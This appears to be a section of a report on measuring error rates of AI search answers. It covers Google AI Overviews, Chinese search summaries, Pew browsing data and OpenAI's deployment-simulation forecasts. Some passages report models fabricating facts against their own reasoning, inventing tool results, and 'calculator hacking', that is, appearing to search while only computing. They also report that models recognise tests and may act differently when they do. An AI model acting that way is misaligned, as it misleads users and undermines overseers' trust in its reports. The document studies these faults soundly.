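| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
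| Vaguely supported | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
| Conflicting | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A loop around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Not found | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

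The cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims (the sum of the last three rows). The average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims would have had one, so they were concentrated in certain overviews. In 64 overviews, the cited pages supported none of the claims.

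Oumi found that 33% of claims in its trivia test were unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. The two tests used different questions, and Oumi checked claims only against the cited passages, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page.

### How far to trust the 11%

Two graduate students, one of them the first author, reviewed the model's work. They found that only 24 of the 1,379 claims it extracted from 100 overviews were faulty, but it had skipped 273 other facts, so about one fact in six was never checked. If the model tended to skip complicated statements, and those are less often supported, the 11% figure is too low.

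The students also relabeled 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. They found no false alarms among the 60 claims it had marked as unsupported, though by the rule of three, up to 5% of such verdicts could still be false alarms. The model's two mistakes were both too lenient, one in each of the supported categories. The students checked only 20 claims with the label that covers 85% of the data. If one in 20 of all the supported claims was actually unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15.5%. However, a lenient verdict might only mean that the model labeled a claim "clearly" supported when it was "vaguely" supported.

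A larger uncertainty is that the software skipped social media and video sites, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which made up about 14% of the citations. A claim that came from a YouTube video would usually count as not found. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the skipped pages supported every contradicted or missing claim they could have supported, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. That minimum looks too low, because a claim that one cited page contradicts and another supports belongs under "conflicting", which still counts as unsupported. Only the claims marked "not found" could become supported, so the minimum is about 6.7%.

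Live information also caused false alarms. In the climate category, which was mostly weather, only 48% of claims had support. The software often downloaded the forecast pages hours or days after the overview appeared, and the temperatures on them had changed by then. The category had only 128 overviews, so this barely affects the total.

An unsupported claim, like the pool's 1962 opening date, may still be true. Google could have got the Coachella claim from a page it didn't cite or from the model's training. A contradicted claim is more likely to be false, but sometimes the cited page is out of date. Some of the other 89% may also be false, as the rocks answer showed. The share of false claims could therefore be higher or lower than 11%. The 11% also can't be compared with the 9% of overviews that were wrong in the trivia test, because that figure counts whole answers rather than individual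 claims.

Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims those sites supported, so citing more credible sites would not necessarily raise that share. Support was highest for health, at 94.8%, and politics, at 93.7%, but the health figure comes from only 74 overviews.

### Two answers on the same page

Hu and colleagues looked for errors without an answer key. Google sometimes shows an AI Overview on the same results page as a featured snippet, which is a passage copied from one web page. If the two disagree, at least one may be wrong.

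The researchers chose baby care and pregnancy, and drew 1,037 questions from ORCAS. They added 471 variants of 157 yes-or-no questions, for example rewording "Can infants have juice?" to ask whether juice is safe or unsafe for infants. Nearly a third of the 1,508 queries were therefore reworded versions of what people had typed. All were complete questions of at least three words, the kind most likely to get an overview. In searches made from New York on April 8 and 9, 2025, overviews appeared for 84% of the queries.

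An overview and a snippet appeared together 322 times and disagreed in 33% of those cases. Most disagreements were about numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts. Others were about how serious a risk was or the age at which something became safe. The two flatly contradicted each other in only about six of the 322 cases (1.8%). One contradiction was about eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage.

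Only a direct contradiction proves that one of the answers is wrong, and the wrong one may be the snippet. Two different time ranges for baby acne could both come from respectable medical sites. Agreement doesn't prove much, since both answers can repeat the same mistake. Three quarters of the overviews had no snippet to compare with. The 33% is a good measure of how often a parent who sees both answers will find them in conflict, which is about 7% of all the searches. We can infer very little from it about how often overviews are wrong.

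Human raters in the study also judged that 0.8% of the overviews, about ten in 1,272, failed to address the question or its topic. This result is more useful than the previous one for measuring unusual answers. It is one of the few direct measurements of how often overviews fail in this way on real questions, although it covers one subject and only well-formed questions.

The figure would have been higher if Google had shown every overview it generated. Hu and colleagues found 157 more overviews hidden in the code of the results pages, and 16% of those were irrelevant. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google evidently filters out some bad answers before showing them, so researchers who collect overviews from the page code without checking which are visible will overstate how often users see bad answers.

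### Questions whose answer is no

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, graded answers to real queries as right or wrong. They began with 307,706 queries from Chinese search logs, each paired with web passages that people had rated for relevance. They kept 12,165 yes-or-no questions that had a checkable answer and a passage containing it. A language model read the passages and recorded the answers, which were yes for 8,385 questions and no for 3,780.

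Between January and March 2026, the researchers collected AI summaries from the search engines Baidu, Bing and Sogou. Each summary was classified as yes, no or uncertain by a vote of three language models. Of the definite answers, over 82% were correct when the right answer was yes, but fewer than 60% were correct when it was no.

Overall, about 74% of the definite answers were correct on each search engine, only about five points more than the 69% a program would have scored by always answering yes. The figure also depends on the mix of questions, and would have been lower if more of the correct answers had been no.

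Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages more often support a claim than explicitly contradict it, and that language models tend to give answers that agree with what a question assumes. The ordinary search results give some support to the first explanation. A simulated user who took the first clear answer in those results was right on only 32 to 45% of the "no" questions, which was even worse than the AI summaries.

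About one summary in five gave no definite answer, and Sogou showed no summary for 3,711 questions. Baidu's summaries gave wrong answers to about 21% of all questions, and Sogou's to about 14%. Sogou's rate was lower mainly because it showed fewer summaries, since the two were almost equally accurate when they gave a definite answer.

These error rates are rough. People who checked 300 of the summaries disagreed with the models' vote on 14% of them, which is large next to a measured error rate of 26%. The recorded answers may also be wrong or out of date, since each came from a stored passage. More than half of the questions were about health, and none of the search engines was Google, so the 26% can't be assumed to apply to AI Overviews in English. These problems are less likely to explain the gap between yes and no, because it appeared in all nine systems that the researchers tested, including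 language models without search.

### A month of real browsing

The best evidence on what people do with AI Overviews comes from Pew Research Center's panel. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing in March 2025 by 900 US adults on the panel who had installed tracking software. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, with 68,879 distinct queries. At an average of 1.3 visits per query, at least two thirds of the queries must have occurred just once. Many of those would be missing from a trending list or a log like ORCAS.

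The software recorded page addresses but not page contents, so the researchers loaded the same searches again on April 10 and 11. About 18% had an overview. In repeated searches by Xu and colleagues, Google was fairly consistent in whether it showed an overview, but the overview's text and sources usually changed. The 18% is therefore probably close to what the panel saw in March, but the wording of the answers they read is lost. The panel study also didn't grade the overviews, so it has no error rate.

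It does show that people seldom open the sources, since only about 1% of visits to a page with an overview led to a click on a cited page. The researchers collected at most three sources per overview, so they may have missed a few clicks. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query. They don't prove that overviews cause people to stop browsing, since overviews may appear more often for questions with a quick answer.

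Users open so few sources that they will almost never discover an unsupported claim. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, about 580 of every 1,000 overviews contain at least one claim that the cited pages don't support. If people open a source for 1% of overviews, regardless of whether the claims are supported, they do so for about six of those 580. Even then they may open the wrong page, because the typical overview in that study cited eight.

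The panel data also show how many overviews a person sees, which the NP Digital survey did not measure. The statistical analysis covers 647 people, who averaged 141 visits to results pages in the month. If 18% of those visits showed an overview, each person saw about 25 a month, or 300 a year. In the survey, 25.3% of people said they had noticed a major error in the year since launch. If each of them saw 300 overviews, they noticed roughly one major error per 1,000 overviews, or somewhat more if a few heavy users saw most of the overviews. The true error rate must be higher, since people miss or forget many errors.

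### How often an overview appears

Two more studies help explain why activation rates differ so much. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) searched from Milan in June and July 2026, using 500 queries from MS MARCO, another released collection of Bing queries. Google showed an overview for 97.0% of the queries in English and 97.6% in Chinese translation. Baidu showed one for 82.0% in Chinese and 4.0% in English.

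In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran several sets of queries through Google on the same two days in December 2025. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of queries from ORCAS, 17.4% of product searches from Amazon (such as "star lamp projector galaxy"), and 94.6% of questions from a Reddit collection in which people ask for explanations of complicated things.

| Queries | Collected | Study | Share with an AI Overview |
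|---|---|---|---|
| US trending searches | March–April 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Amazon product searches | December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | 17.4% |
| All Google searches by a US panel | March 2025, reloaded in April | Chapekis and colleagues | 18% |
| ORCAS sample | December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Baby care and pregnancy questions | April 2025 | Hu and colleagues | 84% |
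| Reddit requests for explanations | December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | 94.6% |
| MS MARCO sample, in English | June–July 2026 | Li and colleagues | 97.0% |

The table can't show a trend because Google has changed AI Overviews over this period and the studies' searches came from different places. But the three rows from Grossman and colleagues cover the same product on the same days, and their rates range from 17.4% to 94.6%, so the choice of queries alone can change the rate by a factor of five. Phrasing also affects the rate, which fell from 86.2% to 76.5% when the researchers cut questions such as "when was the first cell phone call made" down to keywords.

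This makes it risky to infer Google's intentions from how often overviews appear. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 7.5% of trending political queries and linked this to Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, while Grossman and colleagues found them on 93.8% of their political queries. The difference may be because trending political searches are often just names in the news, which is a simpler explanation than Google becoming more cautious between the two studies.

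Grossman and colleagues regard 51.5% as their most representative figure for real users. The panel's 18% should in principle be more representative, because it counts each search as often as people made it, including searches that only lead to a familiar website. But it dates from the spring of 2025, and Google has expanded the feature since. Grossman and colleagues' overall rate of 65.6% for all 11,500 benchmark queries is the least useful, because it depends on how many queries of each kind they included. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a comparison of such studies, warns against treating that rate and the ORCAS figure as if they came from separate groups of queries.

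These differences affect how often people see wrong overviews. If 9% of overviews are wrong, a user whose searches resemble the trending list would see a wrong one on 1.2% of searches, while a user who types questions like those in MS MARCO would see one on 8.7%.

### Errors per hour

After Oumi's test, several news outlets estimated the total number of wrong answers. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (Mickle, Metz and colleagues, New York Times) combined the test result with Google's more than five trillion searches a year and arrived at "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". TechSpot estimated more than 57 million an hour, which is 10% of five trillion divided by the hours in a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. That equals 9% of half of all searches, so Chandler presumably assumed that half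 of them show an overview.

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If 9% of overviews are wrong, the number of wrong overviews an hour depends on how many of those searches produce an overview.

| Share of searches with an overview | Basis | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implicit in the highest press figures | 51 million |
| 51.5% | ORCAS sample | 26 million |
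| 18% | US panel | 9 million |
| 13.7% | US trending searches | 7 million |

Seven million wrong answers an hour is still a lot, but it is a seventh of the figure that assumes every search shows an overview. All of these rows are estimates rather than measurements, because the calculation rests on several assumptions.

The biggest is that the 9% from difficult trivia applies to the overviews people ordinarily see. Multiplying the average activation rate by that single error rate also ignores the possibility that some kinds of search are both more likely to show an overview and more likely to get a wrong one. The correct calculation adds up the kinds of query separately:

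errors per hour = N × (w₁a₁r₁ + w₂a₂r₂ + …)

Here N is the number of searches per hour, w is the share of searches of one kind, a is the share of those that show an overview, and r is the share of those overviews that are wrong. Suppose 10% of searches are questions, 65% of questions show an overview, and 9% of those overviews are wrong. Of the other 90% of searches, 9.5% show an overview, and 3% of those overviews are wrong. The total is then 4.8 million wrong overviews an hour. Applying the 9% error rate to every overview would give 7.7 million.

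The activation rates also cover only American searches, while the five trillion searches are worldwide and in many languages. Trending searches may not represent even American traffic well, and Google may have changed how often it shows overviews since the spring of 2026. The calculation also includes overviews that nobody reads. For example, someone searching for a shop's website may click straight through to it without looking at the summary above the link.

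## What the companies' own records show

Outsiders have to guess at the number of wrong AI Overviews per hour because they can't see what Google's users typed or what answers they got. The companies that run the assistants have those records, so they could check a random sample of real answers and publish the error rate. But they have published only a few isolated figures, mostly for faults that they defined themselves.

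### Long chats with Bing

In February 2023, soon after adding a chatbot to its search engine Bing, Microsoft reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages and that the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns, each turn being one question and its reply. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. About a week later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60.

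The 1% is the share of conversations that were long. It doesn't measure how many went wrong, because many long conversations were probably fine and some shorter ones may not have been. If a turn counts as two messages, 50 messages is 25 turns, so a limit of five turns also cut off many conversations outside that 1%.

Long conversations also contain a disproportionate share of the answers. If the other 99% of conversations average six messages each, the long 1% would contain about 8% of all messages, even if each stopped at exactly 50.

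### One violation in seven million

In Liz Reid's May 30, 2024 post about the glue and rocks answers, Google reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, Google attributed errors to data voids, misinterpreted queries and misread nuance rather than hallucination.

A violation here means content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. Telling a family that the Millbrook pool is open on Labor Day, saying a pound has 12 ounces, or inventing a meaning for a made-up saying doesn't break those rules. If only 1% of overviews were wrong, 7 million overviews would include 70,000 wrong answers but, at Google's rate, fewer than one violation. Some unusual answers could be violations, such as advice to eat rocks, which is potentially harmful, but most would not be.

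The figure is also harder to interpret because it counts unique queries. If a million people type the same words and all see a harmful overview, that counts as one query with a violation. Overviews also change so often that a query may have produced a worse one an hour after Google checked it and found no violation.

The rate also depends on how Google looked for violations. Google would need a random sample of about 21 million queries with no violations to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is below one in 7 million. No team of human raters could read that many overviews in the roughly two weeks since the launch. Google presumably relied on software, or on the feedback and outside reports it said it was monitoring, and either would miss some violations.

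### Searches Google has never seen before

Google's longest-running statistic about its queries is the share that are new each day. Search Engine Roundtable (2022) reports that this share fell from 25% in 2007 to 15% in 2013, and that Google confirmed the lower figure in 2017, 2018 and 2022. Most recently, John Mueller said that AI search has not changed it.

Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before* quotes Google as saying in 2017 that "15 percent of searches we see every day are new". That share has stayed level while the total number of searches has grown. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* compares that figure with the "more than 2 trillion" that Google confirmed in 2016. At 15%, new searches rose from about 800 million a day to about 2 billion.

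New queries probably make up more than 15% of those that get an AI Overview, because a query that nobody has typed before is likely to be long, and Google shows overviews much more often for long queries. If overviews appeared on 40% of new queries and 15% of the rest, new queries would account for 32% of all overviews. Google could calculate the real share and separate error rates for new and repeated queries, which would be far more informative than the 15% figure alone.

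### Factual errors in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI has come closest to publishing an error rate for everyday questions. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested it with web search on, using anonymized prompts representative of what ChatGPT users send. GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the older GPT-4o. TechInformed quotes OpenAI as saying that with extended reasoning, which OpenAI calls "thinking", GPT-5's answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its earlier reasoning model, o3.

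Those reductions don't reveal the error rate. A 45% drop could take it from 20% to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) gives absolute rates for GPT-5.2. A system card is the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. According to the website AIgazine, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers.

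| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

AIgazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40%. The share of answers with a major error did fall by 34% from GPT-5.1, but only by 21% from GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had made major errors more often than GPT-5, the model it replaced.

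The rate per answer is higher because each answer makes at least seven claims on average, by these figures. The per-answer rate of 5.8% is more useful to users. Someone who got 300 such answers would receive about 17 with a major error, so if they remembered three, they would have noticed about one in six.

These are the best published figures for ordinary questions, but they apply to models that reason before answering, and a model did the grading. Only OpenAI has the data to show how closely the prompts resemble real traffic.

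The series didn't continue in the same form. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) included none for factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has one, but it replaces the old prompts with ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Astra was substantially less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both to make any factual error and to repeat the one the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they invite hallucination, and that it expects the error rates to be much higher than in real use.

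Choosing questions that earlier models got wrong also favors a new model, just as a user who retests only the failures makes an update look better than it is. How much this affected the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the flags came from Sol's users.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave a single hallucination rate for Astra. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* and found that the rate was 4.2% at first, then 2%, then 4.2% again by the next day. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. It also said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates.

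A few percentage points of noise is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, the 95% interval around 4.2% would run from about 2.6% to 6.3%, and with 5,000, from 3.7% to 4.8%. Whatever the number of items, the 4.2% isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.8%, because the prompts were different.

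### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has also tried to predict, before releasing a model, how often a fault will appear. It introduced the method in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and has since renamed it "deployment simulation". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the fullest test of the method.

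To forecast how often a new model's replies will have each of 20 kinds of fault, the researchers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything that followed them. The new model writes the next reply to each message, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the replies for faults. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking checks real conversations with the new model. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

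The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that affected 10 in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, got seven right.

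But simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. It helped mainly when behavior changed a lot between the two models, where it was more accurate in eight of 11 cases.

The rates below are per 100,000 replies, for the faults closest to what a user of a search assistant might encounter.

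| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of invented tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted nearly all of that increase. The forecast for fabricated facts got even the direction of change wrong.

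The last row is the largest miss, by a factor of 21. OpenAI calls the fault in that row "calculator hacking". Suppose someone asks what four pool tickets at $7.50 cost. The model enters 4 × 7.5 into its browsing tool, gets 30, and behaves as though it had searched the web. The user may get the right total but be misled about where it came from. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have caught the problem before release. They call this limited evidence because they tested only one fairly common fault and already knew about it.

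To find out why forecasts missed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to real conversations with its users. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as the original replies, but the rates often differed, and these differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software ran the model differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

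Search is harder to replay because the web changes after the original conversation. A question about this weekend's pool hours makes little sense three months later. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and files. A model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. Nobody has shown that this works as well for live web search.

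Replaying conversations has another advantage over a written test because models can often recognize a test and may then behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones.

### Fabrication and ordinary error

The rates in that table are much lower than the error rates on factuality tests. GPT-5.2 Thinking made a major factual error in 5.8% of answers on one test, but Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in only 0.27% of its real replies. The prompts differ, and many ChatGPT conversations don't involve facts at all, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. A reply counts as fabrication only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If an assistant reads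 last summer's schedule and confidently repeats the wrong hours, that error doesn't count.

OpenAI's broader measures of deception have the same limitation. PPC Land reports a deception rate of 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning answers on production ChatGPT traffic, and 4.8% for o3's. These rates help track whether a model misrepresents its work, but a user can't treat them as the chance of getting a wrong answer.

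### Missing conversations and imperfect graders

Unlike forum posts and news stories, a company's records include the total number of answers, so they can be used to calculate how often faults occur. They are also large enough to reveal faults that a test of a few thousand questions would miss. But even 1.3 million conversations can miss very rare faults. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one fault in 200,000 messages. A fault as rare as Google's policy violations, at one in 7 million, would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the GPT-5.4 sample of roughly 700,000 replies. Researchers have proposed statistical methods for predicting such rare behavior.

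The sample also leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, such as one where a user uploads a lease and asks about a clause. These exclusions are reasonable, mostly for privacy, but people who opt out of sharing their data may ask more sensitive questions.

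The grader's accuracy matters even more when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000. It will flag about 124 replies per 100,000, about 100 of them wrongly. OpenAI says it has validated its graders but that they may be imperfect. Its system card for GPT-5.5 gives an example from a different test, where a low score on hateful content turned out to come from requests to translate such text, which the company's policies allow.

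The same grader produces both the forecast and the measured result, so a match between them doesn't show that either is accurate. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after the release, the forecast can match the result perfectly while both are half the true rate.

A single rate per model also hides changes over time. For the typical fault, the weekly rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the model during those weeks, so the weights alone don't determine what users get.

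OpenAI made some of this checkable. The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they revised them after the release. One revision made the forecast less accurate. The system card had implied about 47 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, the revised forecast was 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4. The researchers also disclosed that they had first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better than it was. Outsiders could not have found that mistake because they have no access to the conversations.

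Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Across three models, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to help spot a fault that is ten times as common in one model as in another. But Williams and colleagues could calculate the 2.44 only because they had the real rates.

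### Thumbs down, and asking again

Companies also collect signals from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-down button. These cost almost nothing to collect and cover every topic, but they measure complaints rather than errors. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, users notice a fifth of the errors, and one in 50 of those who notice clicks the button. Wrong answers then produce 20 clicks per 100,000 answers. If users also click on one in 1,000 correct answers, because the answer was too long or told them something unwelcome, they add 95 clicks. The total click rate is then 0.115%, far below the 5% error rate, and most of the clicks are on correct answers.

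Feedback is much better for finding faults than for counting them. OpenAI sensibly uses flagged conversations this way in the Astra card, since each one gives the engineers a specific failure to test. A sudden rise in complaints about one kind of query is also a good warning of a fault. The "disregard" fault would have shown up this way within hours. A slow rise is harder to interpret, because the company may have moved the feedback button or attracted more demanding users.

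A repeated question is a similar signal. Someone who asks about pool hours and immediately asks again in different words may have spotted a mistake, but they may also want more detail or have remembered that they meant the indoor pool. People who believe a wrong answer have no reason to ask again before driving to the pool. An update that made wrong answers more convincing could therefore reduce repeated questions while increasing the harm.

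Total use has the same ambiguity. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* presents growth as good news, and Mohan reports that the number of AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter in its first year. People tend to return to a product they find useful, but they also search more when the first answer doesn't help, and they can be satisfied with a false answer. If AI Mode's error rate had stayed constant, its users would have received at least eight times as many wrong answers in the fourth quarter as in the first.

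## Experiments that make the query or the evidence unfamiliar

A company's records can show that a fault has become more common, but the cause is often unclear because so much changes at once in real traffic. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as a detail in the question or the pages a model can find, and keep the rest the same. This shows what raises the error rate, but not how often users encounter that condition, because the researchers decide how many of the questions have it.

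Assistants hardly ever fail on very familiar questions. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of several AI search products on 249 questions of the form "What is the capital of…?" The only error came from AI Overviews, which gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, the country.

### Facts that changed after training

When a fact has changed since a model was trained, the model has learned the old answer but the web gives the new one. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts from sports, finance, medicine and other fields. Each had an old and a current value, such as a footballer's former and present clubs. All had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models.

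The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its own live web search. They then gave seven configurations (Luna and five open-weight models, one of them run both with and without reasoning) a stored list of ten search results for each fact. The list always included the page with the right answer, so wrong answers could not result from the search engine failing to find it.

Without search, the seven configurations judged 46% to 58% of claims correctly, about as well as random guessing. With the stored results, they correctly answered 85.8% to 95.4% of open questions, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Luna with live search answered 93.5% correctly.

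Those percentages leave out replies in which the model declined to answer, which favors cautious models. The highest score, 95.4%, went to gpt-oss-20b, which was correct in 165 of its 173 counted replies. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 94.4% but gave more correct answers, 201 out of 213. A user who wants an answer would probably prefer GLM-5.3-Flash.

In one test that Luna failed, it was told that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none, and said that he was, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The answer was wrong but not unusual, and a user who followed the link to PayPal's site would probably have felt reassured.

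### Snippets and pages

Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of its sessions with live search. With the stored results, the share of sessions that relied on snippets alone ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b, the smallest model. The table pools all seven configurations.

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers whose citation contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from snippets alone | 6.4% | 6.4% |
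| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Outdated answers were about five times as common when the model used only search snippets as when it cited a page it had opened. But the models chose whether to open a page, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that skipping the page caused the errors. Some of the gap may exist because qwen3-8b, the model that relied on snippets most, was also the least accurate on open questions.

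Sports had the widest gap. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with one in 48 (about 2%) when the model cited an opened page. This may be because the snippets contained the current club for 72% of the sports facts and the old club for 70%, so many lists must have shown both.

In a follow-up experiment using 50 claims that named a player's former club, Walters and colleagues removed the models' choice of whether to read the player's Wikipedia page by putting it in the prompt. gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the number accepted fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. These results are much better evidence that reading the page prevents errors.

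Reading the page didn't always help, though: with it in the prompt, qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 claims, down from 16. The researchers checked which club ranked higher in the model's internal calculations at each layer, using prompts that stated the old club and included the current page. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

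Users could often have caught an outdated answer by clicking its citation. When the researchers asked open questions and requested sources, the cited page contradicted the answer for 27 of 33 citations in outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 in current ones. But few users would benefit from this, since people in Pew's browsing panel clicked a cited source on only about 1% of visits with an AI Overview.

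### Whether to search, and what to search for

Luna searched on all 1,747 prompts about changed facts for which live search was available. But each prompt stated the date, which is a strong hint that the answer may have changed. Kale gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. These questions had no date, only present-tense wording such as "current". The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and got 61% to 71% right.

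Whenever they didn't search, they were wrong. Skipped searches therefore account for about 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and 40% of GPT-5-mini's.

Among the cases Kale examined in which a model searched and still failed, badly worded queries caused 39 to 47% of the failures and poor or outdated sources caused 40 to 53%, depending on the model. Misuse of good evidence caused at most about 16%. In the stored-results experiment, most failures came from misuse of good evidence because the design had ruled out most of the other causes.

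Kale allowed at most two searches per question, though some products search more. All four models were less accurate on questions where they searched twice than on those where they searched once. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 84% with one search and 68% with two. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 67% of the questions where it searched once, but on only one of the eight where it searched twice. The second search may not have lowered accuracy, since models probably search again when the first results are bad.

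*QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in WebSailor, a research agent (a model that can search many times before answering). On very hard browsing tasks, 47% of its batches of queries had a flaw, such as leaving out a detail the agent had already worked out. WebSailor reached the right answer in 11 of 41 runs (27%) without a flawed batch, and in 16 of 259 runs (6%) with at least one. Hard questions could explain much of this difference, because they lead to longer runs with more chances for a flaw.

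Models can answer most questions correctly from search snippets, without seeing full pages, if the search is good. Kale also switched off the models' own search, ran each question through Google, and gave the models a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The models also couldn't skip the search in this setup, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better results.

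### When the search tool refuses

A search tool normally returns something even if no page in its index answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what agents do when the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable. The agents had no warning in the tool's description that this could happen.

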